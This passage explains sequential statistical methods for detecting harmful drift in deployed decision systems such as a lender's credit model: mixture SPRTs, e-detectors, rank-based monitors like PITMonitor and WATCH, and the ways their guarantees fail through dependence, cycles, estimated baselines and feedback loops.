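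This formula is a poor choice for rare harms. It uses a standard deviation of 0.5 for yes-or-no outcomes, whatever their rate, which would give the lender a margin of ±0.68 percentage points after 100,000 labelled decisions. That is too wide to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 1.5%. The actual standard deviation at a 1% rate is about 0.1, and an ordinary interval that uses it has a margin of ±0.06 points. Howard and colleagues also derive a confidence sequence that estimates the variance from the data. Even if it were three times as wide as the ordinary interval, it would easily distinguish the two rates.

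### The mixture SPRT in online experiments

A gambler can't choose the right stake without knowing how bad a fault will be. The mixture SPRT therefore divides the starting money among many gamblers, each betting on a different harm rate. Their combined wealth is a weighted average of likelihood ratios, and the test raises an alarm when this average reaches 1/α. If the system is sound, no gambler can expect to profit, so the combined wealth is also an e-process and Ville's inequality still applies.

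Hedging adds as little delay here as it did with four CUSUMs side by side. If the lender divides the money equally among the same four rates, the test needs about 350 more reviews at a true rate of 2%, which is less than a day's work.

*Always Valid Inference* applies the method to A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to randomly chosen visitors and compares the results. It spreads the bets over a continuous range of effects, which makes the mixture SPRT a test of power one, meaning that it will detect any difference between the two versions if the user waits long enough.

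A conventional test requires choosing a sample size in advance, which means guessing the smallest effect worth detecting. If the guess is too low, the experiment runs longer than necessary, and if it is too high, the test will probably miss the effect. The mixture SPRT stops early when the effect is large and continues when it is small. *Always Valid Inference* proves that, for normally distributed effects and very strict error limits, the mixture SPRT can match the conventional test's power with a vanishing fraction of the sample on average.

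The variance of the bets only needs to be roughly right. In simulations, setting it wrong by a factor of 10 lengthened the average experiment by less than 5%, though a factor of 1,000 doubled it. A commercial testing platform with thousands of clients introduced the method in January 2015. All three authors worked for or advised Optimizely, a company that sells such tests.

### A late change and two kinds of guarantee

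In an A/B test, the two versions differ from the first visitor onwards, but a lending system may run for months before a fault appears. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* that an e-process started before the change uses up its capital on earlier observations. After months of betting against the lending system, an e-process has almost nothing left to bet with when the fault appears.

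With λ = 1.01 and a harm rate of exactly 1%, his wealth after 100 good days is about 10⁻⁶⁸. This is the SPRT without a lower limit, which took 82 days to detect a shift to 2%. Cautious stakes would preserve more of his money, but they don't solve the problem. If he bases his stakes on the average harm rate so far, then after 50,000 good reviews and ten days at 2%, that average is still only 1.09%, and he bets less than a tenth of what he should.

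Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, bring in a new gambler at every observation, each with one fresh unit of money, and track their total wealth, M. If all of them use the same stakes, the total follows a simple rule:

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁) × Lₜ, starting from M₀ = 0

With λ = 1.01, two acceptable decisions followed by a harmful one give totals of 0.99, 1.97 and 5.94. A new gambler joins before each decision, so one always has a full stake to bet, however long the system has been sound.

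If the system stays within tolerance, the gamblers can't expect to hold more than they brought in, which is one unit per observation. At any stopping time τ, therefore,

E[M at τ] ≤ E[τ]

Shin and colleagues call any nonnegative statistic that satisfies this an e-detector. The rule for M is the Shiryaev–Roberts rule with betting factors in place of likelihood ratios, and an alarm limit of b guarantees an ARL of at least b for the same reason. Tracking only the richest gambler's wealth gives a CUSUM-type statistic.

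To allow one false alarm a year at 500 reviews a day, the lender sets b = 182,500. A gambler who arrives just as the rate jumps to 2% needs about 3,100 reviews, or six days, to reach that limit alone. The gamblers' combined total reaches it sooner because those who arrived around the same time are also winning. In six days the system makes about 6,000 extra harmful decisions, compared with 82,000 for the single gambler.

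The main advantage of e-detectors over the classical procedures is that they don't require exact distributions before and after the change. Shin and colleagues demonstrate this with the scores of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, taking the team's points minus its opponent's in every game from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that the difference never exceeded 80 points in either direction and that its average before the change was −1 or lower. They set the e-detector to detect a rise to an average above +1, with an ARL of at least 1,000 games, or more than ten seasons. It raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after the star player LeBron James returned.

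With a single gambler, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, so with α = 1% the lender will probably never see one. The e-detector's ARL guarantee only sets a minimum on the average time to a false alarm, even if one is certain eventually. The lender may insist on the first guarantee if an alarm halts all lending, but an ARL guarantee is probably good enough if an analyst can check the alarm in a morning.

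### The bound on early false alarms

A long ARL alone doesn't prevent early false alarms, but Ramdas showed that e-detectors also limit the chance of a false alarm within t observations to t/b. In the proof, the game stops at the alarm or after t observations, whichever comes first. By then the gamblers have brought in at most t units, so the chance that their total has reached b is at most t/b. For the lender, the chance of a false alarm in the first week is at most 3,500/182,500, or 1.9%.

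Ramdas proved in August 2026 that the bound also holds when the data determine the length of monitoring. If the lender runs the monitor until it next replaces its model, and this takes 90 days on average, the chance of a false alarm by then is at most 45,000/182,500, or about 25%. The converse is also true, in that every alarm rule with this property is equivalent to an e-detector with a limit. (The budget can count reviewed decisions instead of days.)

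The bound rules out some monitors that an organisation might reasonably want. Ramdas describes one for normally distributed data, with an ARL of 100, that is designed to be most sensitive at the start. It has a 10% chance of a false alarm at the first observation and just under 1% at each later one. If the average is already one standard deviation too high at the start, the monitor detects this at the first observation 39% of the time, while no e-detector with a limit of 100 can do so more than about 9% of the time. Its worst-case delay is longer, averaging 11.5 observations instead of 10.8 for a chart with the same limit throughout. A lender that has just installed an update might accept that delay in exchange for a better chance of detecting a problem immediately.

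### PITMonitor

A lender that insists on limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm can still bring in new gamblers, provided that later ones get less money. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, does this in PITMonitor, a monitor for models that predict probabilities. The gambler who arrives at observation t gets

wₜ = 1 / [t(t + 1)]

These amounts add up to one unit over all time, so Ville's inequality applies to the total, which follows the rule

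Mₜ = (Mₜ₋₁ + wₜ) × Lₜ

A gambler who arrives late starts with a small sum and has to multiply it many times. If the lender used these weights with its own stakes and α = 1%, a gambler who arrived after 100 days would need about 6,700 reviews at the 2% rate, or 13 days. One who arrived after ten years would need 17 days. The e-detector would take six days in both cases, so the stronger guarantee roughly doubles or triples the delay.

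PITMonitor tests for changes in calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. It calculates each outcome's percentile in the model's forecast, then ranks that percentile among all earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The monitor uses a histogram of past ranks to bet that the next one will fall where earlier ones clustered. A model whose calibration is poor but unchanging causes no alarm, whereas an improvement in calibration can cause one.

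Farran tested it on 10,000 artificial streams for each of three kinds of drift, with 2,500 observations before the drift and 2,500 after. With α = 5%, it raised a false alarm in 3.8% of streams and detected the drift in all the others. The average delay was 77 observations for an abrupt change and 189 for a gradual one. In the third kind, drift spread in three stages from one part of the input space to more of it, and the delay was 1,919 observations, by which time the last stage had begun.

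ADWIN, an older method that compares the older and newer parts of a variable-length window, did better on every measure. It raised false alarms in 0.9% of streams and had delays of 27, 27 and 115 observations. But it has no guarantee for an endless stream, and these streams contained only 2,500 observations before the drift. Four of the other six methods raised false alarms in about 90% of streams or more, but Farran ran them all with default settings, which a practitioner would have adjusted.

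The short streams also favour PITMonitor. At 500 reviews a day, 2,500 observations are five days of the lender's data. Farran warns that after a long stable period the histogram adapts slowly, and the evidence of a change weakens as shifted data join the earlier observations used for ranking. PITMonitor might therefore miss a late change altogether, so Farran suggests resetting the histogram from time to time.

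### WATCH

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, also bet on ranks, but try to avoid alarms about harmless drift. Their monitor scores each new case by how strange it looks, for example by the size of the model's error, and calculates the share of past cases that look stranger. If nothing has changed, this share, p, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The gambler bets that it will be low or high, with the betting factor

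1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1

The standard version of this game raises an alarm for almost any lasting change. WATCH therefore runs a second game on the inputs alone. When that game detects a shift, WATCH gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. If younger people begin to apply for loans, for instance, WATCH compares them mainly with earlier young applicants. An alarm in the main game then means that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, or that the new inputs are too unfamiliar for reweighting to work. The second game helps distinguish these two causes, because it should detect no shift if only the relation has changed.

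In a test on medical spending data, the mix of patients shifted, but the model's prediction intervals remained at least as reliable as before. The standard game raised an alarm and WATCH didn't. In a test with photographs, WATCH raised no alarm when images were slightly brightened, but it did when most were severely brightened.

Prinster and colleagues tested how quickly WATCH detects harmful changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, compared with the methods of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which track the risk directly. The table gives the average delay, measured in observations, over 200 runs. In the first pair of columns, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, and in the second pair the ARL is 20,000.

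| Data | WATCH, 1% limit | Risk tracking, 1% limit | WATCH, ARL | Risk tracking, ARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH detects changes three to five times faster under the 1% limit, but under the ARL guarantee most of that advantage disappears, and on the bicycle data all of it does. It still needs far less computing time than the risk tracker, whose work grows with the square of the number of observations. The comparison also leaves out that risk tracking responds only to a rise in harm. WATCH can respond to ranks that are unusually low or unusually high, so a change that made the model more accurate could presumably set it off.

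The first four versions of the paper wrongly stated that the weighted p-values are always independent when nothing has changed. The fifth version gives a counterexample with three observations. The corrected theorem requires that each new case doesn't depend on the order of the earlier ones. The null hypothesis in the experiments meets this condition, so the experimental results stand.

### Letting the gambler choose what to measure

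For text and images, it is hard to know in advance what to monitor. Zhou and colleagues, in a paper of October 2026, let the gambler decide this as well. Before each new item, he picks a score f that he expects to be higher after the change than before it, based on the stream so far. The payoff is the new item's score minus the average score of a fixed calibration set from before monitoring began:

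rₜ = f(Xₜ) − (average of f over the calibration set)

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁) × (1 + λrₜ)

This would be an e-detector if the calibration average were exact. With a finite calibration set, the ARL guarantee holds only approximately, and the approximation improves as the set grows.

In simulations, Zhou and colleagues found that 30 items controlled the ARL well. It's less certain that 30 would be enough for an ARL as long as the lender's. If half of all items have some feature, its share in a sample of 30 has a standard error of nine percentage points. The same sampling error affects every bet on that feature while those 30 items stay in use.

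They tested several ways of choosing the score. One gambler trained a classifier on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent an item's content. Another used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about what might have changed. In a stream of restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned the ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The language-model gambler learned to check whether a review mentioned the ambiance. It was the fastest adaptive monitor, only slightly slower than one given the true difference in advance. A fixed monitor whose designers had described the right topic in words was surprisingly slow. In bird photographs, where yellow bills or white crowns became more common, a combination of the two gamblers did best.

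The third test used clinical notes that an AI system had drafted for rheumatologists at the University of California, San Francisco, and the doctors' edits to them, from the 60 days before and after a known model update. All the adaptive monitors were much faster than the fixed ones. Embeddings worked better than questions, probably because the update had altered the whole structure of the notes. But the hospital's staff could see from the questions what had changed. Doctors less often had to reorganise a note or delete irrelevant material. The alarm was correct, but the change was an improvement. A hospital that wants alarms only for harm would have to restrict the questions or test for harm directly.

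### The cost in power

The usual objection to always-valid tests is that they miss effects that a planned test would find. Kurennoy, Dodin and colleagues (2025), in *YEAST*, write that existing sequential tests either limit the number of looks or have low power. Their own test, YEAST, allows a look after every event but needs a maximum number of events, N, in advance. It tracks the running difference in some total, such as revenue, between two groups in an experiment and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds

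z × √(N × V)

where N × V is the estimated variance of the difference at the end. For a 5% chance of a false alarm in one direction, z is 1.96.

This constant limit works because, if there is no effect, a difference that has crossed it is about as likely to rise as to fall by the end. About half or more of the paths that cross the limit therefore finish above it, so the chance of ever crossing is at most about twice the chance of finishing above it. A single test at the end would use a limit of 1.64 instead of 1.96, so testing after every event raises the limit by only 19%.

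Kurennoy and colleagues tried this on the records of a British online shop. They used six months of orders to set the limits, then randomly split the next six months' customers into two groups 100,000 times. To measure power, they reduced the value of one group's orders by 20%.

| Test | False alarms with no effect | Detected the 20% reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Single test at the end | not reported | 68.5% |
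| YEAST | 4.4% | 67.6% |
| Group sequential, O'Brien–Fleming type | 2.7% | 58.5% |
| Best always-valid test of another kind | 0.4% | 23.0% |
| Best mixture SPRT | 0.2% | 14.0% |

The mixture SPRT's false alarm rate was close to zero, well below its 5% limit, because the limit covers monitoring that continues indefinitely and this experiment ended. The difference in power disappeared for a 50% reduction, which every test in the table detected in at least 99% of cases. YEAST also benefited from a period with a third more orders than planned. When monitoring stopped at the planned number, YEAST detected the 20% reduction only 44.6% of the time. Its false alarm rate rose to 16.8% if the variance estimate didn't account for repeat orders from the same customers.

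*Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) offers a more general reply to the objection. Any test with a fixed sample size can be made always-valid by calculating, after each observation, the probability that it will end in an alarm, assuming nothing is wrong from then on. The resulting test agrees exactly with the original at the end. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, use this idea in a stopping rule that raises an alarm once the probability exceeds a threshold.

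Suppose the lender plans 2,130 reviews and will raise an alarm if at least 32 decisions are harmful. After 1,600 reviews it has found 30. Even at the normal rate of 1%, the chance of finding at least two more in the remaining 530 is 97%. If the lender stops early once this chance reaches 95%, it can raise the alarm now. At the normal rate, the probability that the full set of reviews will end in an alarm starts at α, the false-alarm rate of the planned test, and then behaves like a gambler's wealth in a fair game. Ville's inequality therefore limits the chance that it ever reaches 95% to α/0.95, so a planned false-alarm rate of 1% rises to at most about 1.05%.

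Both methods depend on a planned end. They suit an A/B test or the first weeks after a launch, but a lending system may run for years, and neither is designed to detect a fault that appears after the planned sample is complete. A method with high power at the end can also be slow to raise an alarm before then. Suppose the lender applied a constant YEAST-style limit to its harmful decisions over 100 days, with a 1% chance of a false alarm. The alarm would be raised when reviewers had found 57 more harmful decisions than expected. If the harmful-decision rate had been 2% since launch, they would find five extra a day and reach the limit after eleven days. The gambler with λ = 1.01 would need 2.4 days, which would spare the lender's applicants about 9,000 harmful decisions.

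## When the guarantees fail

The guarantees of the SPRT, the CUSUM and the e-detector hold only if the stream meets the assumptions of their proofs. Real decision streams break these assumptions in at least four ways. Successive decisions depend on each other, harm rates follow daily and seasonal cycles, the normal rate is an estimate, and decisions change the outcomes later used to judge them.

### Decisions that go wrong together

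Suppose the lender's applicants all come in couples who apply one after the other, and the system always treats both partners alike. The harm rate is still 1%, but harmful decisions now arrive two at a time. Every step of the CUSUM score is effectively doubled, which has the same effect as halving the limit. The limit of 11.4, which gave one false alarm a year, now works like a limit of 5.7:

ARL ≈ 400 × e^5.7 ≈ 120,000 couples = 240,000 decisions

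The lender gets a false alarm every 2.4 days. Even the cautious limit of 17.4, which was supposed to guarantee at least a year between false alarms, gives one about every seven weeks.

A corrupted file from a credit bureau or a badly scanned batch of payslips can spoil many lending decisions at once. If harmful decisions cluster, runs of them last longer than they would if the decisions were independent, and the monitor wrongly signals a shift in the rate of harm.

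The simplest remedy is to score each cluster once. If the lender counts couples instead of applicants, the original calculation applies again, but the lender has to know which decisions belong together. If it doesn't, it can build the dependence into the test, since an e-detector only requires each bet to be fair given the past. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) gives the example of a stream where the chance of a 1 depends on whether the previous observation was a 0 or a 1.

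Suppose the chance that a decision is harmful is 20% after a harmful decision and about 0.8% after an acceptable one, which makes 1% overall. A gambler who always bets against a rate of 1% with λ = 1.01 expects to gain 19% on every bet that follows a harmful decision, although the system has not changed. He loses that advantage if he bets against 20% after a harmful decision and 0.8% after an acceptable one.

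A third remedy is to set the alarm limit by resampling past data in blocks, such as whole days. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) recommends this for weakly dependent data and lists shuffling individual observations as a common mistake. Shuffling breaks up the clusters, so the resulting limit is too low for the real stream.

### The monitor that fired in every run

Monitors that bet on ranks, such as PITMonitor and WATCH, rely on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the observations is equally probable. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, August 2026) measured what happens when such a monitor runs inside a working system.

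The system forecast five public data streams, including weather, electricity use and road traffic. Three pretrained forecasting models stayed fixed, and a small adapter corrected their forecasts as the true values arrived. The monitor ranked each of the adapter's errors among the previous 250 and bet that the ranks would be unusual. It raised an alarm when its wealth reached 20, a threshold that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5% if the data are exchangeable. Each alarm reset the wealth and made the adapter learn faster for the next 50 steps.

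Han and Qu fixed the design before the runs and tested three versions: the full system, one without the faster learning, and one with a different adapter. They ran each version on five streams with three forecasting models and three random seeds, for a total of 135 runs.

| What the monitor received | Runs with an alarm | Most to expect if the guarantee held |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the real streams | 135 of 135 | about 7 |
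| Exchangeable synthetic scores | 0 or 1 of 60 | 3 |
| Errors of the full system on drift-free synthetic data | 60 of 60 | 3 |

The runs on real data produced between 18 and 1,340 alarms each. The alarms alone don't prove that the monitor was wrong. Han and Qu added no faults to the streams, but they don't claim that the weather or the traffic never changed.

Han and Qu used synthetic data to separate the possible causes. The monitor differed from the textbook version in its window of 250 scores and its resets, so they first ran the same code on independent random scores. It raised no alarms, even with extreme values in the data, so the code alone could not explain the alarms. They then gave the complete system artificial data with a regular pattern, random noise and no drift. Every run raised between 33 and 42 alarms, the first within 67 steps, because the adapter's learning had produced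 a stream of errors that looked like drift.

Switching to an e-detector, which uses the bets differently, didn't help because the bets were already unfair. Han and Qu replayed the recorded ranks through two e-detectors that had behaved correctly on independent data. Both raised alarms in all 135 runs, even with a limit of 100,000. With a limit of 10,000, one raised a median of 320 alarms per run, although its guarantee implied between one and five.

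The alarms also did damage. In the weather stream, a brief episode of large errors made the monitor fire every 5 to 10 steps, so the adapter never left its fast-learning mode. With one forecasting model, the worst single-step error was 12 times as large as without the monitor. With the other two, the adapter broke down in all six runs. Han and Qu traced the breakdown to one part of the response to an alarm, which made the adapter give less weight to its earlier learning. When the true values arrived 96 steps late, as they would in practice, no run broke down, but the monitored adapter still did worse than the unmonitored one.

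The study examines one deployment and one configuration of the monitor, so it provides no estimate of how often such failures occur elsewhere. It does show that a monitor can have a false-alarm rate of 100% even when the theorem behind it is correct and its code behaves correctly.

### Reused outcomes and hidden drift

In an October follow-up, *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the alarms in the drift-free simulation to the adapter's estimate of how noisy the data were. The estimate was still settling when monitoring began, so the scores crept upwards. Each of the eleven variants that kept learning the noise level produced alarms in all 60 runs, while the eight that held it fixed each did so in 1 to 3. A warm-up of 2,000 steps instead of 500 also removed the alarms.

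Holding the noise level fixed made no difference on the real streams, where all 45 runs still raised alarms. Overlapping outcomes were a large part of the problem. Each forecast covered the next 96 steps, and the adapter made a new one at every step, so successive forecasts shared 95 of the 96 values they were scored on. Han and colleagues proved that such scores can't be exchangeable even if the forecaster is perfect. In a simulation that changed only whether values were reused, reuse raised the number of runs with an alarm from 2 or 3 of 60 to 58 or 59. The simulation used the textbook version of the monitor, without the sliding window or the resets.

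The lender would make the same mistake if it fed a 30-day average of missed instalments into its monitor every morning, because successive averages share 29 of their 30 days. It should use each day's new outcomes once. When Han and colleagues kept only every 96th score, the guarantee held again for the perfect forecaster. On the real streams, the share of sequences with an alarm fell from about 65% to 3 or 4%, but they claim no guarantee there because spacing removes the overlap and may leave other kinds of dependence. Even without an adapter, the fixed forecasting models' errors set off the monitor in all 45 runs.

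Adaptation can also hide a real change. After Han and colleagues introduced a large, lasting change, the adapter adjusted to it within 96 steps, while the fixed models' errors stayed at 14 to 17 times their usual level. Within 960 steps, an e-detector monitoring the fixed models' errors raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs, while one monitoring the adapter's errors raised none. A lender that retrains its credit model every week could therefore keep an old copy running on the same applications and monitor its errors too. This may reveal a change in borrowers even when the retrained model has adjusted to it. The evidence comes from only one adapter and five streams.

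### Daily and seasonal cycles

Suppose the lender's harm rate is normally 0.5% by day and 1.5% by night, because harder cases arrive after working hours. Half of the decisions fall in each period, so the average is the usual 1%. But the CUSUM score climbs whenever the rate exceeds 1.44%. Over 50,000 night-time decisions it gains about 20 points on average, so it would pass the limit of 11.4 nearly every night. If the daytime rate then doubled to 1%, adding 250 harmful decisions a day, the score would stay low all day because 1% is the monitor's baseline.

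The remedy is to compare each decision with the normal rate for its hour, day and season, just as risk adjustment compares each patient with the predicted risk. *Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data* reports simulations of charts with a target ARL of 400. Ignoring the variation in the baseline gave an actual ARL between 267 and 296 in two of three cases and about 440 in the third, so the error can also make a monitor too slow. With adjustment, the ARL stayed close to 400.

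Adjusting for a cycle requires enough history to learn it. A month of data contains about 30 daily cycles but only four weekly ones. An annual cycle takes years to learn, and a lender with a single December on record can't tell whether a bad December is normal. Cycles can also be hard to notice. In the electricity stream that Han and colleagues used, the monitored scores were correlated with those from exactly one week (168 hours) earlier.

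Even a well-adjusted score doesn't keep the ARL constant if the mix of cases changes. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* calculates the effect for heart surgeons, using a limit set for an ARL of 7,500 patients. The ARL was about 6,100 with one surgeon's patients, who were at higher risk, and about 10,800 with another's. A lender whose hard cases come mostly in winter would need to recompute its limit as the mix changes.

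### A baseline estimated from too little data

The lender's normal rate of 1% is an estimate. If it comes from reviewers finding 100 harmful decisions in 10,000 files, which is 20 days' work, its standard error is 0.1 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 1.1%. The table shows how a CUSUM that tests 1% against 2% performs when the true normal rate differs slightly from 1%. Each limit gives one false alarm a year if the true rate is 1%.

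| True normal rate | ARL if the monitor sees all 100,000 decisions a day | ARL if it sees 500 reviews a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90% | about 15 years | 3.6 years |
| 1.00% | 1 year | 1 year |
| 1.05% | 3.5 months | 7 months |
| 1.10% | 5 weeks | 4 months |
| 1.20% | 4.6 days | 7 weeks |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point makes false alarms about ten times as frequent in the high-volume monitor and three times as frequent in the other. The calculation looks for the power r that satisfies

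p × 2^r + (1 − p) × (0.98/0.99)^r = 1

where p is the true rate. The ARL grows roughly like e^(r × h). At 1% r is 1, and at 1.1% it is 0.75. Since r multiplies the limit, the monitor with the higher limit suffers more, and a monitor that sees more decisions needs a higher limit to keep false alarms down to one a year. High volume therefore makes the baseline matter more. To get the standard error down to 0.02 points, the lender would have to review about 250,000 files, or 500 days' worth.

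Rare events make the problem worse. *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* (Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues, 2026) simulates charts for disease counts with a target ARL of 150 periods. When the charts used a normal rate estimated from past data and ignored the uncertainty in that estimate, 40% to 60% of them fell short of the target. With an average of one case in ten periods, even 1,000 periods of past data left the ARL varying from chart to chart by 44% of its mean. *The Effect of Parameter Estimation on Upper‐sided Bernoulli Cumulative Sum Charts* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2013) advises looking for a continuous measure to monitor when harmful events are this rare. For example, the lender could track how far each loan exceeds what the borrower can afford.

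Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, raise the limit to allow for uncertainty in the estimated baseline. They treat the estimate as the truth, draw many artificial baseline samples from it, and calculate how much the limit has to rise for each to preserve the ARL. They then choose a limit high enough for, say, 90% of the samples. The extra detection delay in their simulations was modest. Heidema and colleagues found the method too approximate for small counts and replaced it with an exact one. On records of chikungunya infections in returning travellers, the exact method detected nine major outbreaks with one false alarm.

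Others prefer to keep updating the baseline during monitoring. Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, defend the self-starting CUSUM, which revises its estimate with every observation and has exactly the intended ARL for normally distributed data. That ARL is an average over many restarts, each with a fresh set of initial readings. Gandy and Kvaløy object that organisations usually estimate a baseline once and keep it, even after alarms. An organisation with an unlucky estimate is stuck with it, so an average over other possible estimates doesn't help. The lender is in this position, so the objection seems right here.

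A cruder option is to test against the highest plausible normal rate. With 10,000 reviewed files, the lender can be 90% confident that the normal rate is below about 1.13%. A CUSUM that tests 1.13% against 2% takes roughly 40% longer to detect a rise to 2%, or about a quarter of an hour at full volume.

### Decisions that change their own outcomes

A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the predicted outcome. *Performative prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The prediction then looks better in the bank's records than it was.

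In medicine the effect is usually the opposite. Suppose a hospital's algorithm flags 100 patients, each of whom has a 40% risk of being readmitted within 30 days, and an early follow-up appointment halves that risk. If doctors give appointments to half of the flagged patients, about 30 of the 100 are readmitted. If doctors come to trust the algorithm and give all 100 an appointment, only about 20 are. The share of warnings that appear correct falls from 30% to 20%, so a monitor would report a deterioration, even though the algorithm is as accurate as before and more useful.

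*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways to monitor such algorithms. Monitoring only untreated patients makes an algorithm's low-risk predictions look too accurate, because doctors leave the healthier patients untreated. In simulations of a sudden decline in performance, a monitor that ignored this bias detected the decline fastest in some settings and was among the slowest in others.

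One remedy is to randomise some treatment decisions with known probabilities and weight each patient by 1 divided by the probability of the treatment they received. A patient who had a one-in-ten chance of going without an appointment, and did go without, counts as ten patients. The lender does the same when it approves one in fifty refused applicants at random, giving each of them a weight of 50. The method fails for any group that has no chance of receiving one of the treatments, and a hospital can't ethically withhold an urgent treatment at random. Randomising also didn't always speed up detection in the simulations, and it slowed detection when the decline affected the treatment that doctors already chose most often, because fewer patients then received that treatment.

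If the hospital can't randomise, it can estimate the probabilities from doctors' past behaviour. This requires the additional assumption that the recorded data include everything that influences both the treatment and the outcome, which nobody can verify from the data. A good algorithm also makes the estimates less useful, because doctors who follow it closely leave almost no high-risk patients untreated.

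Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, do not use the weights. They compare patients with the same predicted risk and check whether outcomes among the untreated still match the prediction. If the algorithm predicts a 10% risk for a group of untreated patients, about 10% of them should be readmitted, however many others were treated. This works if treatment depends only on the prediction and other recorded factors. It also works if doctors use unrecorded information, as long as the resulting bias stays the same over time, because the monitor detects only changes. A new treatment guideline could change that bias.

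Their CUSUM recalculates its limit for the patients observed and allows for an estimated baseline. In simulations, it usually took longer to detect a decline as doctors' trust in the algorithm grew. With high trust, the weighted method detected nothing, even when given the true treatment probabilities. They also tried their monitor on a model that predicts nausea after surgery, using records from a San Francisco hospital. The monitor raised an alarm in late 2020, but the cause could have been new medication practices, a different mix of patients during the pandemic or the after-effects of COVID-19. In an earlier version of the work, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) require a hospital that retrains its model to keep the data for retraining separate from the data for monitoring.

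An organisation may not know whether its predictions have any such effect. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes finding out by intervention and includes a version for continuous monitoring.

### Replaying the monitor on sound periods

The practical test is to run the complete monitor on past periods when the system was sound and count the alarms. Han and Qu recommend publishing these counts alongside any claim of a guaranteed error rate. The replay has to include everything that will happen in practice, such as retraining, resets, restarts, and late labels in the order they arrived. Their monitor failed when they tested the whole system, although its code had passed when tested alone.

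Suppose the lender's monitor is guaranteed to average one false alarm a year. Replaying it on three sound years of records should produce about three alarms. If false alarms are independent, eight or more would occur only about 1% of the time, so a count of eight is strong evidence that an assumption has failed. But a monitor with a true rate of one false alarm a year has a 5% chance of raising none in three years, so a replay with no alarms can't confirm a rate of one a decade. The lender can create more history by joining randomly chosen past weeks, which preserves any dependence within a week but destroys longer cycles. It should also count alarms in periods it didn't use to set the baseline and the limit.

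Standard tests for dependence do not reliably predict whether a monitor will raise an alarm. In one simulation by Han and colleagues, such a test detected dependence in 58 of 60 runs, but the monitor raised alarms in only 2.

A replay can't establish that the past was sound. If the lender calls a period sound because nobody complained, an alarm in the replay may be a real fault that everyone missed, so reviewers should read the files before the lender raises the limit to prevent the alarm. A replay without alarms also doesn't show that the monitor would detect a fault, because a monitor that can't detect faults would raise no alarms either. To test detection, the lender can insert artificial faults into the old data, for instance by relabelling 1% of acceptable decisions as harmful from a chosen date.

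Past records also can't show how alarms would have changed the stream. The borrowers in those records received the loans and interest rates the lender chose at the time. If an alarm had led the lender to tighten lending, later applications and defaults would have been different, and only a live trial on a small share of decisions can show how.

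## Watching many groups and measures at once

So far the lender has watched one number, the harm rate across all its decisions. That rate may hardly change even when the system badly harms a small group. Suppose recent immigrants receive 1% of the lender's decisions, or 1,000 a day. If a fault doubles their harm rate from 1% to 2%, the overall rate rises from 1% to 1.01%. Even if their harm rate reached 40%, the overall rate would be only 1.39%, still below the 1.44% it must pass before the lender's CUSUM starts to climb.

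Monitoring each group separately may not be enough, because a fault may affect only one region and the lender may want to count wrongful refusals separately from unaffordable loans. Ten groups in ten regions, with two measures for each combination, make 200 streams to monitor.

### The price of 200 monitors

If each of the 200 monitors may raise one false alarm a year, staff receive about four a week, which is enough to make people stop reading them. To hold the total to one a year, the lender has to allow each monitor only one false alarm in 200 years. This raises every CUSUM limit by ln 200, or about 5.3. A stream with 1% of the decisions receives 365,000 a year, so

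limit = ln(365,000) + ln(200) = 12.8 + 5.3 = 18.1

detection delay ≈ 18.1 / 0.00391 ≈ 4,600 decisions

At 1,000 decisions a day, the group's alarm comes after 4.6 days. With the same correction, a doubling of the harm rate in the whole population would trigger an alarm in 84 minutes, so the group is exposed to the fault for about 80 times as long. Most of the difference is due to the group's size, since its alarm would still take 3.3 days without the correction. The number of extra harmful decisions before the alarm is similar, about 46 in the group and 58 in the population, because both monitors need roughly the same amount of data.

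The group does far worse if the lender depends on its 500 random reviews a day. Only five of them concern this group, so the alarm takes about 655 days to go off. By then the system has made some 6,500 extra harmful decisions. Reviewers could take 100 of their 500 files from this group, which would cut the delay to about 40 days, but they can't do that for a hundred groups at once.

### Which errors to limit

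Holding the total to one false alarm a year is only one way to control errors across many streams. Lu, Chen and Li, in *Optimal Parallel Sequential Change Detection under Generalized Performance Measures*, argue that it's often a mistake to run single-stream monitors independently, because the organisation usually cares about some measure of error across all of them. These are the main candidates:

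| Measure | What it limits | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Family-wise error | the chance of any false alarm in any stream | an alarm that halts lending |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | the expected share of alarms that are false | analysts who can afford some wasted investigations |
| False alarms per period | the expected number in a month or a year | planning staff time |
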